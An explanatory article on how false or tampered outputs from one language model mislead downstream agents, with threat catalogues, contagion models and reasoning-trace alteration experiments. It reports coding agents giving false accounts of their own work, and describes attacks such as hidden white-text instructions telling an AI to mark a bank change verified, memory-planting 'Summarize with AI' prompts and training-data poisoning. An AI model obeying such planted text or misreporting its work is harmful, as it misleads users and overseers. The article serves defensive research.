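# Corrupted model outputs as a threat to the AI systems that rely on them

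## How one model's output becomes another model's evidence

Many AI systems now consist of several language models that pass work to one another. For example, one model searches a set of files and writes a summary, and another reads the summary and decides what to do. If the summary is false, the second model may treat it as fact, build on it and pass it on. The falsehood can come from an attacker, a faulty machine or a mistake.

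Suppose a company pays its suppliers using an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with a role, tools and its own working text. This agent is an orchestrator, meaning that it divides up a task and hands the parts to other agents, its sub-agents. It asks a sub-agent for a timber supplier's current bank details. In a shared folder, the sub-agent finds a letter announcing a new account. A fraudster wrote the letter. Its logo is out of date, it has no signature, and the reply address is one character off. The sub-agent's job was to find an account number, so it reports that the supplier changed banks on 3 March and that the new account ends in 4471. The orchestrator pays the next invoice into that account.

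The letter contains no instruction to any agent. All the warning signs were in the letter, but none reached the agent that controlled the money. The summary describes the letter accurately, so checking it for faithfulness to the letter would find nothing wrong.

The sub-agent's report is an upstream output, which is anything a model or tool produces that a later model takes as input. Upstream outputs include reports, plans, memory entries and reasoning traces (the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer). The orchestrator is the downstream model, which reads the output and reasons or acts on it. Each handover of text from one agent to the next is a hop. Corruption means that an upstream output is false or has been altered, whatever the cause. Adoption means that the downstream model states the false claim as true or relies on it. If the orchestrator had held the payment and asked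 someone to phone the supplier, the claim would have crossed the hop without being adopted. An experiment that measures how far false text travels therefore measures something different from one that counts how often models act on it.

### The pipeline as a composition of functions

Write x for the source material, fᵢ for the i-th agent and mᵢ for the message it sends. A chain of n agents then computes

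m₁ = f₁(x), m₂ = f₂(m₁), …, y = fₙ(mₙ₋₁)

or, in one line, y = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …). Each fᵢ includes the agent's role, its instructions and whatever its model learned in training. Where agents form a branching group instead of a chain, mᵢ depends on the messages of all the agents that write to agent i. The pattern of who writes to whom is the group's topology.

The source x appears only once, inside f₁. Suppose two letters announce the same account number, one genuine and one forged, and the sub-agent writes the same summary of both. Everything after the summary is then the same too. Even a more capable orchestrator cannot tell the letters apart, because it receives the same input in both cases. Language models choose their words partly at random, so each fᵢ actually gives a probability distribution over messages, and only a weaker version of this point holds. By the data-processing inequality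 from information theory, further processing of a message cannot restore what the message lost about its source. For this chain, the inequality is I(x; m₂) ≤ I(x; m₁), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

The argument so far assumes that each agent sees only its predecessors' messages, but designers can change that. They can give the orchestrator the letter as well as the summary, so that it computes f₂(m₁, x). Supplying the original source, or a quotation from it, along with the report is called grounding. An independent record also helps, such as one showing that last year's payments went to a different account. Either remedy adds work for the orchestrator, since reading the sources is much of what it delegated.

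### Where corruption enters

The notation makes it fairly easy to list the places where things can go wrong.

- A document that the upstream model read. The forged letter replaces x. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, call the attacker's power here "resource control": the ability to modify files or web pages that a model will take in while it runs.
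- The upstream model's weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour. An attacker can offer a doctored model for others to build on, which changes f₁ itself. Vassilev and colleagues point to research in which such hidden behaviour survived both later fine-tuning and extra safety training.
- The message in transit. Here f₁ works properly and someone swaps m₁ for another text. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes systems whose agents exchange plans and results without checking who sent a message or whether it changed on the way. In one example an attacker registers a fake agent by copying a real one's description, and the other agents start sending it their coordination messages.
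- The hardware or service that ran the model. A failing chip can alter a computation, and a hosting company can run a cheaper model than the one its customer chose. The weights on file are correct, but the f₁ that ran is not the f₁ that the developers tested.
- Stored memory. Agents keep notes, summaries and cached results between sessions, so a message from March can become evidence in June. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attack on Google's Gemini, in which crafted text enters the assistant's long-term memory and distorts its answers weeks later.
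- Honest error. The documents, the weights and the machine are all in order, and m₁ is false anyway.

Security discussions can easily overlook honest error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines real conversations between developers and coding agents for false or unsupported claims by the agents about their own work. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed the way a program sets up its database, but the routine it had written discarded every database command. Such a report is often the main account of what changed, and both people and later agents use it to decide how to proceed. Researchers have also measured failures of this kind in delegated tasks. The paper tentatively attributes the problem to training, where rewards may favour correct code and responses that sound complete, while the faithfulness of a report is harder to score.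 An evaluator that gives credit for a claimed accomplishment without checking the records can reward a false report.

The study starts from conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded. These examples are fairly clean, but they cover only errors that somebody caught. When a downstream agent accepts a mistaken report and moves on, there is no challenge or concession to find.

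### Why the downstream model cannot easily tell

A language model receives its instructions, the user's request, tool results and other agents' reports as one stretch of text, the context window. Piccardo, Italiano and Martino argue in *The Agentic Kill Chain* that this window has become the boundary that matters for security, as the edge of a company's network once was. In their example, an attacker who controls a server that supplies data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and files, can put any content into an agent's window. The content comes through an authorised channel in the expected format, so many ordinary input checks accept it.

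The payment case is similar, except that the trusted source is the orchestrator's own sub-agent instead of a server. The summary arrives over the right channel, and checking the sender's identity would confirm that the sub-agent wrote it, but not that the summary is correct. Piccardo and colleagues find a similar gap in Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. It verifies who is making a request, but not why, or whether the request fits that agent's role.

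A model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so the wording gives little sign of an error. A summary also tends to drop details that a suspicious reader would look for, such as a missing signature or an odd address. Provenance, the record of where a text came from and what has happened to it since, is often not passed on with the text. In longer chains, each agent may also add, remove or rephrase material, and by the third agent a false account number can appear in a report as an ordinary fact.

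Piccardo and colleagues also make the stronger claim that language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions because of how they process text, and that developers cannot fix this as they would a bug. Vassilev and colleagues list partial remedies, including training models to rank their sources by trust and marking untrusted text, but conclude that current measures do not give full protection. Improving these remedies would help much more against hidden commands than against the forged letter. A model that perfectly separated data from instructions would correctly classify the letter as data but could still send the money to the wrong account.

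### False claims, hidden instructions and poisoned training data

Suppose the fraudster writes a second version of the letter with the same account number and an added line of white text on the white page. The line tells any AI system that reads the file to mark the change as verified and leave out the sender's address. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that gives it instructions that did not come from its user. When the text is in a document or web page that the model consults, security writers call this indirect prompt injection.

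The two letters attempt the same theft but require different defences. A filter that looks for commands addressed to a model could catch the second letter but not the first, which reads like an ordinary business notice. Suppliers do change banks, and the key sentence in a genuine notice could be identical to the one in the forgery. Whether that sentence is corrupt depends on who owns the account, which can't be determined from the sentence itself.

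An instruction can also become a false record. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button sends the assistant a prompt telling it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. This is prompt injection, but if it works, the assistant's memory may hold only a short note that the company is trustworthy. A later session that reads the note sees the claim without the command that created it.

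Training-data poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. The attacker inserts or changes some of the examples from which the model learns. Vassilev and colleagues describe a practical way to do this when a dataset is a list of web addresses, as some are. The attacker buys expired domains on the list and replaces their content. The poisoning affects the model's weights, so its effect is present in every system that uses the model. The forged letter changes no weights, and if someone deletes it and every note made from it, the sub-agent is as sound as before. But if a model is later trained on corrupted outputs, a false report among them can become part of its weights.

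### Names and catalogues

These problems have no settled name. Security writers use "cognition poisoning" and "inference corruption", among others. Piccardo and colleagues use "semantic infection" for the contamination of what an agent takes in, "perception poisoning" when a data server causes it, and "cognitive compromise" for the damage to the agent's reasoning. "Cognitive poisoning" also has a narrow sense, in which a tool behaves well until an agent trusts it and does harm only at the final action. Names vary even within official lists. In the slides by Sotiropoulos, the same entry appears as both "Memory & Context Injection" and "Memory & Context Poisoning".

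Each of the main catalogues covers part of the threat. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, has a taxonomy of 17 types of threat to agents, which Fidelis Security describes as the fuller document behind a shorter list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the shorter list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. It has entries for poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents and "Cascading Failures". The last is closest to the subject here, and Sotiropoulos defines it as "When a single corrupted output triggers multi-agent harm". He gives the example of a detection agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, after which defence agents accept the alert and shut systems down. The false alert could be either hallucinated or planted. NIST's taxonomy is narrower. Its index has no entry for one model's output misleading another, and Vassilev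 and colleagues exclude failures that involve no adversary, such as unintentional errors. They also classify false documents in a model's reference store as indirect prompt injection, although a false document need not contain instructions. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning" covers both false information and malicious instructions, and "Runtime Response" covers a compromised tool that returns deceptive data. Both entries assume an adversary.

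These lists record expert judgement rather than measured frequency. MITRE grades its techniques by maturity, as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized" (both of the entries just mentioned are "feasible"). Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach real incidents to many of their ten entries, but only as illustrations. The 2026 edition of OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models is a partial exception, because OWASP (2026) tested the experts' ranking against records of real incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the experts' vote still carries three-quarters of the weight, and the other quarter comes from data on 6,639 incidents that had enough detail to classify.

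The vote and the incident data disagreed most on the risks relevant to this subject. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen out of the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP attributes the low count to defenders' hard work, which means fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims seldom noticed them. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data, and it finished seventh. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, that entry covers false or unsupported output credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. The best available count therefore suggests that practitioners underrate false output. However, it combines cases of people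 misled by chatbots with cases of agents misled by other agents, and it doesn't measure how often a false claim persists when one model passes it to another.

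## Mathematical models of how a false claim spreads between agents

A forged account number that reaches one agent may stop there or end up in every report the group produces. Several researchers have tried to predict the outcome from how readily agents adopt what they read, how often they drop a false claim, and who writes to whom. Their equations come mostly from epidemiology, where similar quantities determine whether an infection dies out. The mathematics is simple enough to check by hand, and worth checking because the main condition for growth doesn't work for a one-way chain, which is about the simplest arrangement of agents.

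### From a single handover to a condition for growth

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu et al., 2026) models how one false claim spreads through a group of agents that exchange messages in rounds. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. Relying on the claim counts as adopting it, so an orchestrator that pays the forged account has adopted the claim even if it never repeats the account number. The average of sᵢ(t) over all agents, called the coverage, is the expected share of the group that has adopted the claim by round t.

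Between rounds, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. This one number covers forgetting, self-correction and outside checks. An agent that doesn't hold the claim may pick it up from the agents that write to it. If gᵢ(t) is the chance of that, then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) gᵢ(t)

To find gᵢ, Xie and colleagues assume that each upstream agent holding the claim gets one chance per round to pass it on, and succeeds with probability β. Agent j holds the claim with probability sⱼ, so its attempt fails to produce adoption with probability 1 − βsⱼ. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of these terms, and

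gᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))

where j runs over the agents that write to agent i. For example, suppose β is 0.4 and two sub-agents both report the forged account as genuine. Each report fails with probability 0.6 and both fail with probability 0.36, so the orchestrator adopts the claim with probability 0.64.

Early on, all the sⱼ are small. Products of two small numbers are then negligible, which leaves gᵢ ≈ β Σⱼ sⱼ, and the factor 1 − sᵢ is close to 1. Let A be the matrix with a 1 in row i and column j when agent j writes to agent i, and a 0 otherwise. With s(t) for the whole list of adoption probabilities and I for the identity matrix, the update becomes

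s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

Each round multiplies the list by the same matrix. After many rounds the list grows or shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A. The claim grows from a small start if this factor exceeds 1, which gives the condition

βρ(A) > δ

The spectral radius, ρ(A), is the average factor by which the number of routes through the group multiplies with each extra step, measured over many steps. If five agents all write to one another, each message has four readers, so the number of routes quadruples with each step and ρ(A) is 4. In a star where a hub exchanges messages with four workers, a claim goes from the hub to four workers in one step, and four copies return to the hub in the next. The number of routes quadruples every two steps, or doubles per step on average, so ρ(A) is 2. In a one-way chain, no route can continue past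 the last agent, so ρ(A) is 0.

### The fitted values

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ for groups of five agents, running 20 trials of five rounds for each topology. The spectral radii below follow from the graphs defined in their appendix.

| Topology | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
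| Chain with some reverse links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.73, depending on the links | 0 to 1.47 | 0.82 |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 0.98 |

The star and the mesh satisfy the condition by a wide margin, and the claim reached nearly every agent in both. But this is a weak test, because any group in which a message can return to its sender has a spectral radius of at least 1, so with δ this close to zero, almost any β would satisfy the condition.

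The near-zero δ is probably due in large part to what the experimenters tracked. For this fit, they used a meaningless random codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. This measures copying rather than adoption, and an agent has no reason to correct a codeword, since it isn't false.

The fit also starts every agent at the same average level of infection, which discards information about where the codeword entered. It uses two adjustable parameters to predict only four points on each curve, so the typical error of about 3 percentage points for the star and the chain is less impressive than it looks.

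The large variation in β is also odd, because in this model β describes the agents and A describes their connections. β should therefore stay roughly constant when only the connections change, but it falls from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the mesh. If four upstream agents each had an independent 0.92 chance of passing on the codeword, all four would fail only about 4 times in 100,000. The lower β in the mesh may mean that reading the same thing four times doesn't give four independent chances, although the uniform starting level could also distort the estimate.

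Xie and colleagues later refitted the model to logs from their attacks on six agent frameworks. The fitted β ranged from 0.22 to 0.985. Two frameworks with the same star topology had values of 0.22 and 0.47, so a designer can't determine β from the topology alone. The model also fit these logs much less closely, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

In another set of fits, the sign of βρ(A) − δ was a poor guide to how far a claim spread. In one star-shaped team, a layer that screened messages between agents cut β from 0.42 to 0.04, and final coverage fell from 0.80 to 0.04. The difference βρ(A) − δ fell from 0.65 to 0.07 but stayed positive, so the condition still predicted growth. Growth of 7% a round adds very little coverage in a short run, so in practice the size of the difference is more useful than its sign. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a "theoretical heuristic"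 and don't offer it as a calibrated measure of risk.

### Why the condition fails for a one-way chain

In the appendix's chain of five agents, each agent writes only to the next one. The chain's spectral radius is zero, so the condition becomes 0 > 0.005, which is false, but the codeword still reached 92% of agents.

The algebra is correct, but the spectral radius describes what happens after many rounds. In a chain with any recovery, the claim eventually dies out because nothing comes back to the first agent to renew it, but it can reach every agent before then. If one agent certainly holds the claim at the start, the fitted values give an expected 0.995 + 0.92 = 1.915 holders after one round. The claim has therefore nearly doubled its reach in a system where the condition rules out growth.

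In a chain where each agent runs once, the claim survives k hops with probability βᵏ, where β is the probability that it survives one hop. If β is 0.92, the claim survives four hops with probability 0.72 and five with probability 0.66. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which models how evaluators' preferences pass between agents, uses the same formula with a separate factor for each link.

This calculation holds only for a single pass. The agents in the experiment had five rounds, so an agent that ignored the codeword once could copy it later. Two chances at each hop would raise the success rate per hop from 0.92 to 0.9936, and the codeword's chance of surviving five hops from 0.66 to 0.97. The 0.66 figure is best read as an illustration of how losses compound, not as an estimate for a working pipeline, because it comes from repeated rounds of copying a codeword.

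Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoid the long-run threshold altogether. They treat every call to an agent as a separate point in the graph. Even agents that talk in circles then form a one-way graph, because a later call can't affect an earlier one. Let W be the matrix that records how strongly an error in one call's output changes the outputs of the calls that read it. The total effect of an error comes from adding up every path:

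I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

where L is the number of links in the longest path. The sum always stops, so nobody has to assume anything about the long run. In a simple chain with the same factor β at each link, it becomes 1 + β + β² + …, which is the expected number of agents that end up with the claim after a single pass.

To estimate the matrix, Yu and colleagues ran the same task with and without an inserted error and compared each agent's inputs and outputs. They scored several kinds of error separately, including factual errors and unsupported content. They then predicted how much the final output would change on new tasks, across three Qwen models and six workflows. The predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for a regression that predicted the change directly from the inserted error. The method's advantage in predicting the size of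 the change was much smaller, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. The method looks useful for identifying fragile designs, but less so for predicting how large the damage will be.

### Accuracy needs many links and containment needs few

Agents exchange messages because a second opinion can correct a mistake, but in the models so far, every added link helps a false claim spread. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) includes both the benefit and the danger in one calculation.

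They follow one false claim and place each agent in one of four states, which an observer can read off from its messages:

- Susceptible: the claim is absent from the agent's working text, and so is any correction.
- Exposed: the agent has received the claim but hasn't asserted it or passed it on.
- Infectious: the agent asserts the claim, uses it or passes it on as true.
- Corrected: the agent explicitly rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

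An orchestrator that has someone phone the supplier before paying goes from exposed to corrected without becoming infectious. If the record of the call later drops out of its context, the orchestrator becomes susceptible again.

Exposed agents adopt the claim at rate σ and reject it at rate ν, so a fraction σ/(σ + ν) of them adopt it. Some agents have already checked the facts and are immune for the time being. Multiplying that fraction by the share of agents that aren't immune gives the effective susceptibility q. Let τ be the total exposure that one link carries while its sender remains infectious. When all agents and links are alike,

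R = qτρ(A)

R corresponds to the reproduction number in epidemiology, roughly the number of new adopters that each adopter produces early on. In the deterministic version of the model, a small outbreak fades if R is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Niu and colleagues also prove a general version in which each agent has its own rates. In that version, R is the spectral radius of a matrix whose entries give the expected number of adoptions that one agent causes in another.

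Agents benefit from communicating because each one takes a majority vote over the answers it has. Each agent starts with its own answer, which is correct with probability p, and receives one answer from each of its d neighbours. All d + 1 answers are independent and equally reliable. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be correct as the number of answers grows. For any achievable target accuracy, there is therefore a smallest number of neighbours, k*, that reaches it.

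The theorem joins the two halves. Suppose links run both ways and every agent has at least k* neighbours. The spectral radius of such a network is never below the average number of neighbours, so it is at least k*, and therefore

R ≥ qτk*

If qτk* is 1 or more, no network can be both accurate enough and safe from a growing error. If qτk* is below 1, the safest network that is accurate enough is a connected one in which every agent has exactly k* neighbours, provided such a network exists.

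Niu and colleagues work through an example with 32 agents, each right 65% of the time on its own, a target accuracy of 90% and τ = 0.12. An agent with 15 neighbours reaches about 89%, and one with 16 reaches just over 90%, so k* is 16. R is then at least 0.12 × 16 × q = 1.92q, and a safe network is possible only if q is below about 0.52.

- At q = 2/3, R is at least 1.28 and no accurate network is safe.
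- At q = 1/3, regular networks with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent meet both requirements.
- At q = 1/6, even a full mesh is safe, with R at 0.62.

These inputs are illustrative, and it is generous to assume that the answers are independent. Thirty-two copies of one language model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. A vote among them would then improve more slowly than the formula predicts, and might never reach 90%.

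The threshold is also less sharp in finite groups. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 random runs and counted an outbreak when at least seven of the 32 agents became infectious. At q = 1/3 with 16 neighbours per agent, R was 0.64, but 4.6% of runs still produced an outbreak. With 30 neighbours, R was 1.20, but only 19.6% of runs did. A claim introduced by a single agent can easily disappear by chance before it spreads, even when the average trend is upwards.

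#### When each sender has a fixed amount of influence

The conflict between accuracy and containment depends on the assumption that τ is fixed for each link, which gives an agent with 30 readers 30 times the total influence of an agent with one. Niu and colleagues also consider the case in which each sender has a fixed total influence b, split equally among its readers. As long as every agent has at least one reader, R then equals qb for every topology, so the threshold does not depend on the network's density.

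Density can still affect how far a claim spreads. In simulations with a fixed budget and q = 2/3, R stayed at 1.2, but the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% depending on the number of neighbours.

It isn't obvious which assumption suits language models. An agent that posts a report to ten others delivers the whole text to each of them, which looks more like fixed influence per link. But an agent that receives thirty reports may give each one less weight. If every agent divided a fixed amount of attention among its incoming messages, then by the same algebra the threshold would again not depend on density. To find out which assumption fits better, researchers would have to measure how adoption changes as an agent receives more messages.

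#### The test with grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3 and 36 invented two-choice questions. They planted a wrong answer in one agent and passed it to that agent's neighbours. Each neighbour also had correct private evidence, labelled with a reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The wrong answer was always labelled 0.80.

With two neighbours per agent, the planted answer produced an average of 0.667 new adopters in the first step. The average was 1.333 with four neighbours and 1.667 with five. The share of exposed neighbours that adopted the answer was 0.333 each time, so more links produced more adopters only because more agents saw the wrong answer.

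These numbers follow almost entirely from the design. In all 420 decisions, the model took the answer with the higher displayed reliability label and gave "unsure" when the labels tied. Two of the six private labels, 0.74 and 0.78, were below 0.80, and the experimenters rotated the labels evenly among the agents. One third of exposed neighbours therefore had to adopt the wrong answer, and 2/3, 4/3 and 5/3 follow by multiplication. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that this tests instruction-following and doesn't estimate how susceptible the model would be without such labels.

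For the 12 questions where the spread was allowed to run to its end, the wrong answer reached 20% of the other agents when each had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five. Once every agent with a low private label had seen the wrong answer, adding links converted no more agents.

### Two related models

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, replaces the single β with an adoption probability that depends on the situation. It rises with the source's stated confidence and with the source's influence in the network, and falls as the two agents' answers diverge. These probabilities form a matrix P. If H(t) lists the share of false claims in each agent's output at round t, then

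H(t+1) = P H(t) + ε(t)

where ε(t) stands for newly generated errors and random variation. The condition for decay is that the spectral radius of P is below 1. Jamshidi adds a bound under which false content shrinks by at least the factor ρ(P) in every round. That bound fails for a one-way chain, where ρ(P) is zero and all false content should vanish after one round, although the claim has only moved on to the second agent.

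The paper's practical indicator is a reproduction number, R₀, defined as the average row sum of P. This can differ from the spectral radius. In a star with one hub and five workers, where each of the ten directed links has an adoption probability of 0.5, the average row sum is 10 × 0.5 / 6, or about 0.83. That points to decay, but the spectral radius is 0.5 × √5, or about 1.12, which points to growth.

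Jamshidi's own results don't fit the interpretation of R₀ very well, because false content rose even when R₀ was below 1. In an undefended ring of agents, R₀ was 0.86, but false content rose by 18% between the first and last rounds. With the full defence, R₀ was 0.81, which the paper describes as controlled attenuation, but false content still rose by 8%. New errors, represented by ε(t), may explain this, since they can increase the total while each old error fades.

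*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies similar mathematics to unsafe courses of action that one agent adopts from another. It treats how often a problem starts separately from how far it spreads. If an agent goes wrong on its own with probability p at each decision, the chance of at least one failure over M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 decisions.

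To model the spread, let d be the expected number of agents that receive an affected agent's work before it recovers, and let q now be the chance that each recipient continues the unsafe course. When all agents are alike, R₀ = dq. If R₀ is below 1, the expected total number of affected agents is 1/(1 − R₀), which is 2 when R₀ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. Sizeable cascades can therefore occur even below the threshold.

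The matrix version of this formula also works for the one-way chain, because it adds up paths instead of measuring long-run growth. For six agents in a row, each with a 0.92 chance of passing the problem on, it gives an expected total of about 4.9 affected agents. Wu and colleagues didn't measure contact rates, recovery rates or R₀, and they note that this would take experiments on instrumented clusters of agents.

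### What the shared assumptions leave out

All the epidemic-style models above start from a single claim or deviation, and most treat exposures as independent and the rates as fixed. Experiments on how agents respond to their peers cast doubt on the independence assumption.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked the small model Mistral 7B whether it would share a political post after some of its contacts had done so. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the model shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. A rule that gives each sharing contact the same independent chance of persuading the model can't explain this increase, because it predicts a probability of at most about 0.10 with 20 sharing contacts. A rule based only on the fraction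 of contacts sharing also fails, because that fraction is 20% in both cases.

The content of the post could matter just as much. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, the agent shared it with probability 0.82, compared with at most 0.23 for the other three posts. A β measured with one claim may therefore be inaccurate for another.

When Baumann and Starnini measured agents' responses separately for each number of contacts, standard cascade theory predicted the outcome of simulations with 1,000 agents fairly closely, including the point at which a post took off. The predictions were wrong when they averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts. However, an agent can share a post without believing it, and the prompt told these agents to maximise engagement.

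Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, studied something closer to the adoption of a false claim. They told an agent how many of its ten peers accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and asked whether it accepted the forecast too. Acceptance followed an S-shaped curve, staying low until enough peers agreed and then rising quickly. If each exposure had acted independently, acceptance would have risen fastest at the first endorsement and then levelled off. For a plausible forecast, the halfway point came at 3 peers if the prompt described them as experts and at 9.4 if it described them as unreliable.

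A threshold like this changes which networks are dangerous. Banerjee and Moghaddas compared networks of 30 agents with the same average number of links. The claim reached an average of 67% of agents in networks where an agent's neighbours were mostly neighbours of one another, against 43% in random networks. Tight clusters supply the repeated endorsements that an agent needs to accept the claim. The spectral condition would not reflect this difference, because rearranging links into clusters doesn't raise the spectral radius when every agent keeps the same number of neighbours.

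The recovery rate wasn't fixed either. Agents surrounded by believers rarely gave up the claim, so a consensus that had needed a group of permanent believers to start survived after the experimenters removed that group. With a constant δ, an agent would drop the claim at the same rate however many of its neighbours believed it. These results come from two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral 7B, and the prompt described the agent as someone who tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept. That instruction may well have produced part of the threshold.

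Following one claim at a time also leaves out competition between claims. In the payment example, the supplier's genuine account number could spread through the same messages as the forged one. Xie and colleagues include any such effect in δ. Niu and colleagues calculate the accuracy of the majority vote separately from the spread of the false claim, so correct answers cannot displace the false claim in their model.

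Finally, the spreading models mostly begin with one corrupted agent, but many agents may read the same bad source. Yu and colleagues compared the two situations on questions that require evidence from several documents. An error inserted at one agent lowered the accuracy of the final answer by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The same kind of error in the agents' shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. If the forged letter is in a folder that every agent reads, they can all get the false account number without passing it to one another.

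## Experiments that alter a single model's written reasoning

The spreading models need a figure for how often an agent adopts a false claim it reads. An experimenter can study adoption with a single model by taking a reasoning trace that led it to a correct answer, changing a step, and handing the trace back as the model's own earlier thinking. The question and the rest of the trace stay the same, so if the model now answers wrongly, the altered step is probably the cause.

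Suppose a model has worked out the price of three crates at £40 and two at £15. Its trace contains the steps 3 × 40 = 120, 2 × 15 = 30 and 120 + 30 = 150. The experimenter changes the first step to 3 × 40 = 130. If the model relies on this step, it will answer 160. It could instead point out the mistake and correct it, or ignore the altered step and answer 150.

Experimenters either return the whole trace to the model and ask for the answer, or delete everything after the altered step and have the model continue from there. Supplying the start of a model's output in this way is called prefilling. The choice between the two designs matters a great deal.

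### One wrong digit

Changing a single digit in a model's written reasoning can mislead it. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write long reasoning traces, to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. It found the right product, 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit in the trace, so that the product read 159,973,389,714,262, and asked the model the question again with the altered trace attached as its previous thought. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication. Its running totals were correct until the last addition, where it wrote the false product.

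Cui and colleagues call this "compromising thought". They tested five reasoning models on six word problems with large numbers, again changing one digit of a result. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the traces, so the other four models were given another model's work presented as their own.

The paper's "compromising rate" is an average score across answers. When one digit is altered, an answer scores 1 if it contains the false digit and 0.5 if it doesn't. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1.00, so they adopted the false digit every time. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67, so it adopted the false digit a third of the time, and its o3-mini averaged 0.50, so it never did.

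Stating in the prompt that the trace contained errors and telling the model to ignore them helped less than one might expect. Kimi k1.5 and Doubao still scored 1.00, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.83. The score for o3-mini rose to 0.75, which may be noise in such a small sample. DeepSeek-R1's scores appear to rest on only three problems, because it stopped without answering the others.

In separate arithmetic tests, the models generally resisted better when more digits were altered. Models that accepted the supplied result tended to write much shorter reasoning than they had without the trace, so they may have checked the result only briefly.

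The experiment tested models from early 2025 on a handful of problems, so the exact rates don't mean much. Another weakness is that the altered digit was in a result, often the final one, so a model could give a wrong answer by copying that number without using any of the reasoning.

### Following the steps or copying the answer

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) argues that many trace-alteration experiments share this weakness. They often use GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". In the crate example, a model could answer 150 by copying the last line, regardless of the steps above it.

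When Garcia gave the small open model Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to problems, it answered 97% of the problems correctly. Its accuracy stayed at 97% or 98% when there were errors in the first or middle third of the solution, but fell to 21% when they were in the last third. An experimenter could easily conclude that the model's answer depends mostly on the last steps of the reasoning.

Garcia then removed the answer line, left the other steps in place, and repeated the test on 300 problems. Errors in the last third now lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points instead of 76. The model had been sensitive to the last third mainly because that part contained the answer.

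Another experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Reasoning steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Altered | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Altered | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Errors in the steps barely reduced the models' accuracy when the last line was correct. Correct steps helped somewhat when the last line was wrong, but both models still got most of those problems wrong.

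Such small models don't seem to copy simply because they can't do the arithmetic. Qwen 2.5-3B solved 58% of problems from the steps alone, with no answer line, compared with 6% from the question alone. When Garcia added a strengthened version of the wrong answer line, the model gave that wrong answer 87% of the time. The wrong answer's position also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer came at the end of the reasoning, and 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question.

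Larger models copied less. In the Qwen 2.5 family, with the same format throughout, the share of wrong answer lines that the model followed fell from 59% at 7 billion parameters (learned weights) to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Two other models with 14 billion parameters followed more of them, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 30% for Phi-4, so size isn't the whole explanation. Garcia tested only open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on traces with an explicit answer line. The finding is a good reason to distrust results from small models, but it doesn't show that the largest models copy in the same way, and they mostly don't if the trend with size continues.

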